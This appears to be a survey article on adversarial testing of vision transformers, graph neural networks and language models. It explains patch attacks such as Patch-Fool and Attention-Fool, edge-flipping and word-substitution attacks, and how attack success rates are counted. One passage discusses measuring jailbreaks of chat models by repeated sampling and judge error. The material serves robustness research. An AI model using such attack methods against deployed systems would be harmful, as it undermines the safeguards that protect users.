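# Testing vision transformers, graph neural networks and language models against adversarial patches and inputs

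## The models, the attacker and the measures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The alteration is often small, such as a few stickers on a road sign, a couple of swapped words in a news story or one extra link in a social network. The idea is older than modern neural networks. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace it back through attacks on spam filters in 2004. They credit two groups with independently working out, in 2013, how to produce such inputs by optimisation, using the model's gradients.

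In an adversarial test, a researcher takes a model (the tested model, which papers also call the victim or target model) and decides which input changes to allow. The researcher then searches those changes for one that makes the model fail, and counts how often the search succeeds. The result depends on the allowed changes and the quality of the search as well as on the model, so two results that look comparable often can't be compared directly.

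### Three kinds of model

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced the vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). They took the Transformer, a neural network design built for text, and applied it to images with as few modifications as they could. The model cuts an image of H by W pixels into squares of P by P pixels, which gives HW/P² squares. For example, a 224×224 image cut into 16×16 squares gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 squares. They call these squares patches, but "image tokens" is a safer name because an adversarial patch is something different, a small region of the image whose pixels the attacker may set freely.

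Each 16×16 image token starts as 768 numbers, one for each pixel in each of three colours. A learned linear map turns these numbers into a vector, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The model also puts an extra token with no pixels at the front, and the final state of this token determines the predicted class. In each layer, self-attention compares every token with every other token, turns the comparisons into weights, and gives each token a weighted average of information from all of them. A small network then processes each token separately. The base version has 12 of these layers and 86 million parameters.

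Self-attention is interesting to an attacker because it is global. A convolutional network, the older standard design for images, combines only neighbouring pixels in each layer, so a disturbance in one corner spreads gradually. In a vision transformer, a single token can influence the other 195 in the first layer, and an adversarial patch that exactly fills one token covers only about half a percent of the picture. Experiments are needed to tell whether this makes vision transformers easier to fool in practice.

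A language model similarly splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a vector for each and, if it is a Transformer, mixes the vectors by attention. A text classifier outputs a label, such as "positive" for a film review. A generative model outputs more text, and a person or program then has to decide whether that text counts as a failure.

A graph neural network takes as input a graph, which consists of nodes, edges between them and a list of features for each node. In a citation network, the nodes are papers, the edges are citations and the features might record which words a paper contains. The usual task is to predict the class of nodes whose labels are missing. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, for instance, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) train on 10% of the nodes, tune on another 10% and test on the remaining 80%. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses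 in Images, Graphs and Text*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019) describe a basic mechanism similar to convolution, in which each layer combines the vectors of a node's neighbours and passes the result through a learned map. With two layers, the prediction for a node depends on everything within two steps of it, so an attacker can change the prediction without altering the node's features, and sometimes without altering any of its edges.

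### The attack as a search

Training a classifier means adjusting its parameters θ so that the loss becomes small. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the model's output for an input x gets further from the correct label y. An attack uses the same machinery in reverse: the parameters stay put and the input moves. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem as

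$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

where δ is the change and S is the perturbation set, all the changes that the rules of the test allow. In their experiments S contains every change that moves no pixel by more than a small amount ε. For an adversarial patch, S looks quite different: the pixels inside the region may take any valid value and the rest may not move at all. The budget is the number that limits S, whether that is ε, the area of the patch, the number of edges or the share of words.

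The standard way to attack the maximisation is projected gradient descent (really ascent, since the loss goes up):

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each pixel, whether raising or lowering its value increases the loss. The attacker keeps only the sign, moves every pixel by a step α in the direction that increases the loss, applies the projection Π to return the result to the nearest allowed input, and repeats. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single such step, with the step size equal to the whole budget. For an adversarial patch, the projection only restores the original pixels outside the patch region and clips those inside to valid values.

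The procedure isn't guaranteed to find the worst input in S, because the loss surface has many local peaks and the climb ends on one of them. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around individual images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small photographs). The peaks lay far apart, but their heights were nearly the same. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, though they granted that isolated higher peaks might exist. This is decent evidence for small images and faint changes to every pixel, but rather weak evidence for patches and weaker still for graphs.

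The method also relies on pixel values being, for practical purposes, continuous. Edges and words are discrete, since an edge is either present or absent and no word lies 3% of the way from "good" to "bad". An attacker can still compute a gradient, but a step along it produces something that is not a graph or a sentence.

One way to attack a graph's discrete edges with gradients is relaxation, which *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) describes along with its drawbacks. The attacker treats edges as if they could take any value between 0 and 1, runs projected gradient descent, and reads the resulting changes as probabilities of flipping each edge. The attacker then draws several graphs from these probabilities and keeps the most damaging one within budget, which may do less damage than the fractional graph. Greedy search avoids fractional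 edges by scoring the possible single flips, making the most damaging one, and repeating. A greedy run with a budget of 20 edges also gives the results for every smaller budget, though Mujkanovic and colleagues note that greedy attacks tend to be weaker.

Text attackers mostly choose replacements from lists. In *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021) collect substitutes for each word or two-word phrase from two lexical databases, try them on the model, and keep the one that most lowers the probability of the correct label at each position. They then combine up to 20 replacements, adjusting the order as they go, because replacing the three individually most harmful words together may fail even when replacing only the first and third succeeds. In one example, changing "New York" to "Empire State" changed the model's label for a story about executive pay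 from Business to Sci/Tech.

The discreteness of text also makes it harder for an attacker to preserve an input's meaning. Slight changes to thousands of pixels leave a picture recognisable, but changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and the model's new answer may then be correct. Testers therefore need to check separately whether an altered input keeps its true label.

The attacker also has to choose which quantity to maximise. Loss is a stand-in for error, but Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that a higher training loss doesn't always mean a stronger attack. When the aim is to make the model misclassify as many nodes as possible, an attack with a badly chosen objective wastes edge changes on nodes the model already gets wrong.

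### What the attacker can touch, know and want

An evasion attack alters the inputs to a trained model, while a poisoning attack alters the data before training. Poisoning is the harder problem for the attacker to solve because the model's parameters depend on the altered data, so in principle each candidate change produces a different trained model. Attackers either reuse changes that worked for evasion or compute gradients through the training procedure. Poisoning is a natural attack to study on graphs because, in the common set-up, the nodes to be classified are already in the graph during training.

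The next choice is how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and parameters. Hardly any real attacker knows this much, but Vassilev and colleagues explain that assuming it tests a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs, which may include confidence scores (a score-based attack) or just the final label (a decision-based or hard-label attack). Scores make a large difference because the attacker can delete a word and see how the confidence changes. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) observe in *LimeAttack* that deleting one word hardly ever changes the label. They instead mask random sets of words, record the resulting labels, and fit a simple linear model to estimate which words matter.

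Grey-box covers the cases between white-box and black-box, but papers define it differently. Vassilev and colleagues allow a range of cases, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters. For Ngo and colleagues, a grey-box attacker has the training data and labels and uses them to train a separate model, called a surrogate. The attacker then attacks the surrogate instead of the tested model, hoping that the changes transfer. Saxena (2020), in *TextDecepter*, classes knowledge of the training data as black-box. Xu and colleagues use grey-box for an attacker who needs the tested model only while training a generator of adversarial examples. Readers who want to know what an attacker knew therefore have to check each paper's set-up as well as the label.

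"Targeted" also has more than one meaning. Usually a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong class, and an untargeted attack may produce any wrong class. This distinction matters a lot for a classifier with a thousand classes but disappears when there are only two, because only one class is wrong. Ngo and colleagues instead call an attack targeted when it aims at chosen nodes, whatever class those nodes end up in. Mujkanovic and colleagues call an attack on a single node local, and an attack on the whole test set global.

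Finally, the attacker may compute a fresh change for every input or look for a universal one that works on many. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) defines the universal attacker as one who maximises the average loss over the data with a single perturbation ξ:

$$\max_{\xi \in S} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(\theta, x_i+\xi, y_i)$$

Projected gradient descent can also find a universal perturbation, using a small random sample of the m inputs at each step. Typically, m has to be large for the perturbation to work on inputs not used in the search. A universal attack is harder because one perturbation can't suit every image equally well, but it fits the case of a printed sticker, which has to work on whatever the camera captures.

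### Counting successes

In an example with 1,000 test inputs, the model classifies 800 correctly before the attack and 200 after it, all from the original 800.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 800 / 1,000 | 80% |
| Robust accuracy | 200 / 1,000 | 20% |
| Success rate over correctly classified inputs | 600 / 800 | 75% |
| Error rate under attack | 800 / 1,000 | 80% |
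| Drop in accuracy | 80% − 20% | 60 points |

Published papers have used the name "attack success rate" for each of the last three measures. Yang and colleagues divide the number of inputs that flip from right to wrong by the number that were right before the attack, which gives 75%. Zhu and colleagues write a formula that divides the number of misclassified inputs by the size of the whole dataset. As written, it gives 80%, and it would give 20% even if the attacker did nothing. Saxena subtracts the accuracy after the attack from the accuracy before it, which gives 60 percentage points.

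Graph papers use a variant of this measure. Ngo and colleagues report the misclassification rate over target nodes that the model classified correctly before the attack, which is again 75%. The pseudocode in the same paper, however, counts the nodes that are still classified correctly and labels the total "success rate", which would make it 25%. This is presumably a slip, but anyone who reimplements the benchmark from the pseudocode will get the complement of each intended rate.

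Three other measures can be calculated from clean accuracy c and robust accuracy r. The success rate over correctly classified inputs is (c − r)/c, the error rate is 1 − r and the drop in accuracy is c − r. These measures can differ widely for the same attack. Yang and colleagues' convolutional classifier for questions from Yahoo! Answers has a clean accuracy of 71.21%, and one version of their attack succeeds on 88.58% of correctly classified inputs. If the clean accuracy also holds on the 1,000 samples they attacked, robust accuracy is about 8%, the error rate about 92% and the drop about 63 points.

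The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. Suppose an attack reduces model A's accuracy from 95% to 30% and model B's from 70% to 25%. The attack is more successful against A if we count only the inputs each model classified correctly before the attack (68% versus 64%), but B has the higher error rate under attack (75% versus 70%). Both measures are valid, since the first isolates the effect of the attack and the second shows how often the model fails under attack. Reporting robust accuracy together with clean accuracy is the least ambiguous option.

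Success rates are even less well defined for generative language models, because these models may answer the same prompt differently each time. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine a published comparison of two jailbreaks, attacks that get a model to comply with harmful requests. One method scored 31% with one response per request. The other scored 89% with 392 responses per request, and counted as successful if the response selected as most promising passed. A request that succeeds 1% of the time on a single try will succeed at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each unaltered request from Llama 2 7B Chat, without a jailbreak but at a setting that makes its output very random, at least one response passed for 83% of the requests.

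Researchers can count successes more strictly as well as more loosely. *The Great Pretender* (2026) defines the success rate by an explicit threshold for repeated trials. Raising the threshold from 1 to 10 can sharply cut the reported rate for the same attack, because prompts that succeeded once by luck no longer count.

The reported success rate also depends on the judge, the person or program that decides whether a response counts as a success. If α is the true success rate, the expected reported rate is TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α), where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly passes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that are equally vulnerable, at α = 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The reported rates are 60% and 46% because the judge errs towards "success" on one model and towards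 "failure" on the other. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) adds that if the judge's error rates vary between attack methods, the ranking of the attacks can change too. Image classifiers have little or no such problem, because their predictions can be compared directly with the labels.

### What a failed attack leaves open

If the attack in the worked example had broken none of the 800 inputs, that would not have shown that the model was robust. The search might have stopped at a low local maximum, the gradients might have been numerically useless, or the attacker might have chosen a bad step size. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that one well-known graph attack can get weaker against the same model merely because the attacker uses Adam, a popular optimisation routine, instead of plain gradient descent. As Mądry and colleagues put it, one can never be certain that a given attack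 finds the "most adversarial" example.

By contrast, anyone can confirm a successful attack by running the model on the altered input. An attacker who breaks 600 of the 800 inputs shows that true robust accuracy, the share of inputs that would survive every change in the perturbation set, is at most 20%. A second attack can lower this upper bound but cannot raise it, provided the researcher counts an input as broken when either attack breaks it. Researchers who look for the smallest harmful change to each input, instead of fixing a budget, also get an upper bound. If they find a harmful change that needs four edges, the smallest needs four or fewer.

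A lower bound requires a proof, called a certificate, that no change within the budget alters the model's correct answer for a given input. If certificates covered 120 of the 1,000 inputs, true robust accuracy would be between 12% and 20%. Narrowing that range would take a stronger attack or a tighter proof.

Most published models come with no certificate, so the upper bound is often the only measure available. Its value depends on how hard the researcher tried to break the model, which is difficult to audit from outside. The usual requirement is an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) offers a checklist of common mistakes, but warns that some completely ineffective defences would probably satisfy every item on it.

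## White-box patch experiments on vision transformers

In published white-box tests, the robust accuracy of one widely used vision transformer ranges from 12% to 63% against an adversarial patch the size of a single image token. The tests use the same model and patch size, so nearly all of this variation comes from differences in the attacks.

### Patches on convolutional networks

The adversarial patch is older than the vision transformer. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, designed one that an attacker could make once and then put into any scene. They solved

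$$\hat p = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log \Pr(\hat y \mid A(p,x,l,t))\right]$$

where A(p, x, l, t) is the image x with the patch p pasted in at location l after a rotation or rescaling t, and ŷ is the class the attacker wants. Training runs over random images, positions and transformations, so the patch can't rely on a particular background. They trained patches against five convolutional networks and tested each patch size on 400 random images. As a control they pasted in a picture of a real toaster, which was much worse at producing the answer "toaster" than the optimised patch.

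Those patches had to cover about 10% of the image to work in about 90% of the tested conditions, according to Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, who wanted to know what a smaller patch could do without touching the main object. They used a 42×42 square near the corner of a 299×299 image, about 2% of the area. Their loss raises the score of the target class and lowers that of the class the model currently prefers. Against Inception v3, a convolutional network, patches made for one image and one position produced the target class in 91% of trials and some wrong class in 98%. Shifting such a patch by a single pixel was enough to bring back the original answer. Patches trained over 100 images and random positions were less fragile, and produced the target class on 74% of attempts with new images. (The first two figures are for patches whose pixel values may lie outside the range of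 a real image. The 74% is for valid pixels, and without that limit it rises to 89%.)

The two groups disagreed about why patches work. Brown and colleagues thought that the patch is more salient to the network than any real object. Karmon and colleagues tested this by changing the whole patched image with gradient steps until the model returned to its original answer, then mapping where the changes fell. Many fell outside the patch, and for some images hardly any fell inside it. This test is rather indirect. With a vision transformer, a white-box attacker can work more directly, by reading the attention weights inside the model and trying to change them.

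### Attacking whole tokens

Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde (2021), in *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers*, aligned the attack with the model's grid of image tokens. They ranked the tokens by the size of the loss gradient over their pixels and changed only the top K, with no limit on how much each pixel could change. They tested this on 300 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. When the attack changed one 16×16 token, robust accuracy was 13.62% for the original vision transformer (ViT) and 17.27% for DeiT, a later family with a similar design and more data-efficient training. Two convolutional networks from the ResNet family, with 50 and 101 layers, scored 19.90% and 49.50%.

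The abstract reports that ResNets do better by up to about 30 points, but that figure depends on ResNet-101. The gap between DeiT and ResNet-50 is eight images out of 300. When the attacked squares were shrunk so that each was smaller than a token, the transformers did about as well as the ResNets or better, so the alignment between patch and token seems to matter as well as the area.

### Patch-Fool

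Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, used the model's attention to design their attack. Transformers had outperformed convolutional networks in earlier tests with faint noise over the whole image, and they did so again in this paper. When every pixel could change by up to 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, DeiT-S (the small version) had a robust accuracy of 53.70%, compared with 35.00% for ResNet-50. The team suspected that such attacks suit convolutional networks, so they built one around the token instead.

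The attacker first chooses which token to change. Each layer of the transformer runs several attention computations side by side, called heads. Let $a_j^{(l,h,i)}$ be the weight that token i gives to token j in head h of layer l. The total attention that token j receives in layer l is

$$s_j^{(l)} = \sum_{h,i} a_j^{(l,h,i)}$$

and the attacker picks the token p with the highest total in layer 5. Later layers are a poorer guide, probably because by then each token has absorbed information from many others and no longer stands for one square of the image.

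Next, the attacker changes the pixels of token p to maximise

$$J = J_{CE} + \alpha \sum_{l}\sum_{h,i} a_p^{(l,h,i)}$$

J_CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which grows as the model assigns the correct class a lower probability. The second term is the attention that token p receives from all tokens in all layers, with α set to 0.002.

The two terms can conflict, since a change that draws more attention to the patch may also make the correct class more likely. For each layer, the attacker therefore compares the gradient of the attention term, g_l, with the cross-entropy gradient, g_CE. If they point in opposing directions (a negative dot product), the attacker removes the opposing part:

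$$g_l' = g_l - \frac{\langle g_l,\, g_{CE}\rangle}{\lVert g_{CE}\rVert^2}\, g_{CE}$$

For example, if g_CE = (1, 0) and g_l = (−2, 1), their sum, ignoring α, is (−1, 1). A step in that direction reduces the cross-entropy, which helps the model. The correction changes g_l to (0, 1), so the sum becomes (1, 1). This step raises the cross-entropy, although here it also slightly reduces the attention the patch draws.

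This correction mattered more than the attention term. Fu and colleagues ran 250 steps of the Adam optimiser on each of 2,500 ImageNet images. On DeiT-B, the base version, cross-entropy alone reduced robust accuracy to 22.12% with one token attacked, and the full attack reduced it to 18.95%. When they added the two terms without the correction, robust accuracy was 63.46%, which would have led a researcher to conclude that DeiT-B was fairly robust.

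They also compared ways of choosing the token, using cross-entropy alone so that the attention term could not affect the result. Robust accuracy with one token was:

| Tested model | Random token | Token with largest gradients | Token with most attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 7.41% | 11.70% | 6.25% |
| DeiT-B | 24.76% | 24.67% | 22.12% |
| ResNet-50 | 31.57% | 24.00% | – |
| ResNet-152 | 32.09% | 22.64% | – |

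A ResNet has no attention weights, so the best attack on it uses gradients to choose the square. The comparison between DeiT-S at 6.25% and ResNet-50 at 24.00%, two models of roughly similar size, supports the headline claim. The 17.75-point gap is large and doesn't depend on the attention term. In the main comparison, which uses the full attack on the transformers, the gap is slightly smaller at 16.31 points, so the attention term apparently added nothing on DeiT-S.

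Fu and colleagues' claim that the transformers are consistently less robust is too strong for the larger models. DeiT-B and ResNet-152 are half a point apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance on 2,500 images, and they differ clearly only when the attacker may change two tokens (1.32% against 7.41%). The table also shows that location matters less for the transformers. Choosing the square well lowers ResNet-152's accuracy by more than nine points and DeiT-B's by fewer than three.

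### When the ranking flips

Transformers are more robust than ResNets to faint noise over the whole image but less robust to heavy noise in one token. Fu and colleagues used two variants of the attack to look for the point where this advantage reverses.

Mild Patch-Fool limits how far each pixel in the chosen token may move. With one token, robust accuracy was:

| Limit per pixel | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
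|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 66.83% | 51.16% |
| 16/255 | 60.62% | 43.71% |
| 32/255 | 45.83% | 35.18% |
| 128/255 | 14.50% | 24.64% |
| None | 6.25% | 24.00% |

The ranking of ResNet-50 and DeiT-S changes somewhere between 32/255 and 128/255. By then, ResNet-50 has lost nearly all the accuracy that a single square patch can remove, while DeiT-S's accuracy keeps falling.

Sparse Patch-Fool limits the number of pixels instead. The attacker learns an importance value for every pixel along with the perturbation, and changes only the k pixels with the highest values. At 0.5% of the image, k is about 250, nearly all of one token's 256 pixels. When the changed pixels are all in one token, accuracy is 7.89% for DeiT-S and 24.00% for ResNet-50. When they are spread over 16 tokens, the two models are about equal, at 1.44% and 1.24%. When the attacker can change pixels in any token, DeiT-S does better,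 at 3.57% against 0.16%.

Fu and colleagues infer that transformers are weak against dense changes and strong against scattered ones. They may well be right, but some of the apparent robustness to scattered changes is probably a search failure. An attacker who may change pixels in any token can do everything that an attacker limited to 16 tokens can do, so removing the limit can't raise true robust accuracy. But DeiT-S's measured robust accuracy rises from 1.44% to 3.57% when the limit is removed, which means the search got worse.

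The results of Joshi and colleagues also fit badly with those for the mild variant. With five tokens and a limit of 1/255 per pixel, they report 15.28% accuracy for ViT and 31.22% for ResNet-50, so the transformer is less accurate under very faint changes. Fu and colleagues report the opposite order with four tokens and a limit of 8/255, with 28.33% for DeiT-S and 15.02% for ResNet-50. Different models might explain some of this. But Joshi and colleagues give their limit as 1/255 in one place and 8/255 in another, so the larger table from Fu and colleagues is the safer guide.

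Adversarial training, in which the model learns from perturbed images, narrows the gap between model types. After training against changes of up to 4/255 over the whole image, the smallest DeiT's accuracy against one unrestricted token rose from 4.01% to 22.48%, and ResNet-18's rose from 12.66% to 23.48%. Both models stayed below 3% against four tokens.

### Attention-Fool and the small-gradient problem

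Patch-Fool maximises attention weights, but Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) argue in *Give Me Your Attention* that these are the wrong quantity to maximise because the gradients through them are very small.

In each head, every token has three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The head scores each pair of tokens by taking the dot product of the first token's query and the second's key, then dividing by a constant. The softmax function exponentiates a token's scores and divides each result by their sum, producing weights that add up to one. The head then uses these weights to compute a weighted average of all the values for each token. A patch can therefore do harm by changing its own token's value, which is what other tokens receive from it, or its key, which affects how much of that value they receive.

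The product rule gives the gradient one term for each route:

$$\nabla_X\left[A(X)\,X\,W_V\right] = \left[(\nabla_X A(X))\,X + A(X)\,1_X\right] W_V$$

X holds the tokens, A(X) holds the attention weights, W_V is the learned map that produces the values, and 1_X is a matrix of ones. Lovisotto and colleagues measured the two terms in trained models and found that the first, which runs through the attention weights, was typically about 20 times smaller than the second. Gradient descent on cross-entropy therefore works mostly through the values, almost as if the attention weights were fixed. The imbalance is milder in the last layers. In the twelfth layer of ViT-B, the base version of ViT, the first term is about a quarter the size of the second.

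This happens because of the softmax. If a token has attention weight a, the derivative of a with respect to the token's own score is a(1 − a). At a weight of 0.001, the derivative is about 0.001, so a small increase in the score has almost no effect. Yet raising the score by seven would give the token about half of all the attention. The attacker would have to raise the score a long way before seeing much benefit.

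Attention-Fool avoids the flat stretch by maximising the scores before the softmax. For one head, the loss is the average score that all n tokens give to the patch's token i*:

$$L_{kq}^{hl} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} B_{j i^*}^{hl}$$

B is the table of scores for head h in layer l. The gradient with respect to each score is now 1/n, however little attention the patch receives. The attacker combines heads and layers with log Σ exp, a smooth version of the maximum, so the search can concentrate on the heads that are easiest to capture. A variant counts only the scores from the class token, which has no pixels of its own and determines the prediction. The attacker adds either version to the cross-entropy loss.

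The attacker must also first rescale the queries and keys in each head to a common average length. Without this step, the attack on ViT-B largely failed, leaving the model's robust accuracy at about 80%, close to its clean accuracy of 85.0%.

In a simplified model with random inputs, Lovisotto and colleagues found that one token can capture nearly every query more easily when the weights are larger, there are more dimensions and the average input is further from zero. Off-centre inputs put the queries in one cluster and the keys in another, so a key that moves towards the query cluster gets closer to nearly all of the queries at once, instead of moving closer to some and away from others. Trained transformers appear to meet these conditions. In the first layer of DeiT-B, the largest singular value of the combined query and key maps (the most they can stretch any input) is 175, compared with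 0.8 before training.

For the main experiment, they put a 16×16 patch in the top left corner of 1,000 ImageNet images and ran 250 steps of projected gradient descent. Some runs added momentum, which moves the patch along a running average of recent gradients instead of only the latest one. Robust accuracy was:

| Attack | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 80.6% | 85.0% | 82.0% |
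| Cross-entropy | 55.1% | 13.5% | 36.0% |
| Cross-entropy + class-token scores | – | 2.6% | 33.7% |
| Cross-entropy, momentum | 49.0% | 3.1% | 16.8% |
| Cross-entropy + class-token scores, momentum | – | 0.1% | 13.1% |

With the new loss, a patch covering 0.5% of the image reduces ViT-B's accuracy to 0.1%. Covering a full token again matters, since the same attack with an 8×8 patch, a quarter of the token, leaves accuracy at 50.1%.

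The new loss helps much less when the attacker wants one particular wrong class. With momentum, it raised the success rate from 42.7% to 43.6% on ViT-B and from 75.2% to 77.1% on DeiT-B. DeiT-B was much easier to steer to the chosen class, although it was the more robust of the two models in the table.

### How much depends on the attack

On DeiT-B, momentum alone cut robust accuracy by 19 points and the new loss alone cut it by about 2. Momentum is a general optimization technique, not specific to attention, so much of the difficulty that seemed specific to the softmax in this model may have been the ordinary difficulty of climbing a rough loss surface. On ViT-B, either change was enough on its own, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

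The two papers together allow a comparison of nine attacks on DeiT-B, all with one 16×16 patch on a 224×224 image:

| Attack on DeiT-B | Tested by | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Patch-Fool, losses simply added | Fu and colleagues | 63.46% |
| Patch-Fool loss, re-implemented | Lovisotto and colleagues | 52.9% |
| Cross-entropy | Lovisotto and colleagues | 36.0% |
| Cross-entropy + class-token scores | Lovisotto and colleagues | 33.7% |
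| Cross-entropy, token with most attention | Fu and colleagues | 22.12% |
| Full Patch-Fool | Fu and colleagues | 18.95% |
| Cross-entropy, momentum | Lovisotto and colleagues | 16.8% |
| Cross-entropy + class-token scores, momentum | Lovisotto and colleagues | 13.1% |
| The same, patch in the centre | Lovisotto and colleagues | 11.7% |

The papers use different test images and patch locations, so gaps of a few points mean little. But every figure is an upper bound on roughly the same quantity, and only the lowest ones are informative about the model.

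It is fair to conclude from the second row that Patch-Fool's loss is fragile, but the 52.9% shouldn't be taken as a measurement of the full attack, for which Fu and colleagues report 18.95%. To compare losses directly, Lovisotto and colleagues dropped Patch-Fool's choice of location and replaced Adam with projected gradient descent with momentum. The location probably explains little of the difference, because in Patch-Fool's own tests a random token was only about 3 points worse than the best one. That leaves the optimiser and the way the two loss terms combine. The re-implemented loss did far worse than cross-entropy with momentum (16.8%), so the attention term was harming the attack, much as it did when Fu and colleagues simply added the terms.

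The patch's location strongly affects how vision transformers compare with convolutional networks. With the patch in the corner, cross-entropy with momentum left ResNet-50 at 49.0% accuracy and DeiT-B at 16.8%, a gap of 32 points. When Lovisotto and colleagues moved the patch to the centre, ResNet-50 fell to 31.1% and DeiT-B rose to 20.9%, reducing the gap to 10 points. When Fu and colleagues chose the best square for each model, using cross-entropy alone, the gap was 2 points. Most of DeiT-B's apparent disadvantage therefore arises because a patch in the corner is less effective against a ResNet.

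ViT-B stays near zero wherever the patch is placed. ViT-B and DeiT-B have essentially the same architecture and differ mainly in training, so the difference between their results is a reason not to attribute everything to attention. Gu and colleagues and Bai and colleagues addressed this problem by comparing transformers and convolutional networks under matched training.

### Capturing a detector through one token

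The clearest evidence that capturing attention can cause failures comes from attacks on DETR, an object detector that passes the features from a convolutional network through a transformer. Lovisotto and colleagues put a patch of up to 64×64 pixels, less than 0.64% of the image area, near the top left corner of 100 photographs and tried to make DETR miss objects elsewhere. They aimed the attention loss at one of at least 625 tokens in the first transformer layer. They ignored objects that lay mostly under the patch to avoid counting local damage.

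Detectors were scored by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100, rising as a detector finds more objects and falling with false detections. The DETR version with a ResNet-101 base scored 54.41 without a patch. Cross-entropy alone reduced this to 31.76, and adding the attention loss reduced it to 2.07. The attention loss alone was equally effective, reducing the score to 2.05. With smaller patches, however, it was sometimes no better than cross-entropy on two of the four versions of DETR.

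They then restored the one targeted token to its state in the clean image and left everything else as the patch had made it. This raised the score from 2.07 to 48.85. The same repair after the cross-entropy attack raised it only from 31.76 to 33.35. So the attention attack works through that token, while the cross-entropy attack does its damage elsewhere.

*Corrupting Attention* (2026) extends the idea from patches to faint changes over the whole image. Its attack pushes the attention weights in a detector's encoder towards a pattern the attacker chose in advance. Several quite different patterns degraded detection substantially, which suggests that disrupting the usual distribution of attention may be enough to do harm, even without drawing all of it to one place.

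### Newer encoders and robots

Newer training methods have not removed the weakness. In *STRAP-ViT*, Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested ViT-B and DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, before adding their own defence. Their patches measured 40×40 to 50×50 pixels, six to ten times the area of one token. A 40×40 patch made by the method of Brown and colleagues reduced accuracy on ImageNet from 80.5% to 3.6% for ViT-B and from 83.8% to 7.2% for DINOv2. A 50×50 LaVAN patch reduced it to 0.3% for ViT-B and 4.1% for DINOv2. Generative Dynamic Patch Attack was much weaker at 40×40, reducing accuracy to 31.9% and 37.6%, respectively.

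DINOv2 is a few points ahead each time, but the exact figures may be unreliable. The DINOv2 results include an impossible accuracy of 100.3%, and three rows for an attack with several patches exactly repeat the figures for Generative Dynamic Patch Attack. The broad finding that large patches break both undefended models agrees with the earlier work.

Several small patches may do more harm than one large one. In *Filtered-ViT*, Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025) put one to four LaVAN patches in the corners of ImageNet images. They tested Smoothed-ViT, a defended transformer that classifies many partly hidden copies of an image and takes a vote. They report that its robust accuracy was 35.3% with one patch covering 4% of the image and 31.2% with four patches covering 1% each. Their own model did better against four patches (46.3%) than against one (36.7%). Their measure counts only answers that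 win the vote by a set margin, so these figures can't be compared with plain robust accuracy. Their "clean accuracy" also falls as the number of patches rises, which is odd because it should be measured on images without patches.

Attention-based attacks also target vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) chooses a patch location much as *Patch-Fool* chooses a token, placing the patch where the words of the instruction direct the most attention. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) uses attention in the loss instead. The loss compares the model's attention with and without the patch, rewarding extra attention from action-related words to the patch and penalising extra attention to the rest of the image.

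*DRIFT* (2026) measures how far a patch shifts attention in a robot policy called π₀. With the patch in view, the robot closed its gripper almost at once, without approaching the bowl it was supposed to pick up. On the clean image, 1.7% of the attention from the word "bowl" went to the area where the patch would go, which made up 3.5% of the image. With the patch there, this rose to between 28% and 33% over the first three steps of a failed run. The shift could be a side effect of whatever made the robot fail, and checking this would require a test like the token repair on DETR.

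## Edge, feature and node-injection experiments on graph neural networks

An attacker can target a node in a graph directly or through its neighbours, but has to search a large, discrete set of possible changes. Cora-ML, a citation network used in many tests of graph neural networks, has 2,810 nodes and therefore about 3.9 million pairs of nodes between which an edge could be added or deleted. The graph is usually also the training data, so changing it may change the model as well as its input.

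### How one edge flips a prediction

In a toy model, each node has one number. The model averages a node's number with those of its neighbours, and assigns the node to class A if the average is positive and class B if it is negative. The target node t has the number 0 and two neighbours, a with 2 and b with −1. The average is (0 + 2 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.33, so the model assigns t to class A.

The attacker can add an edge from t to c, a node elsewhere in the graph whose number is −2. The average becomes (0 + 2 − 1 − 2)/4 = −0.25, and the answer changes to class B. Deleting the edge between t and a instead also changes the answer to class B, since the average becomes (0 − 1)/2 = −0.5.

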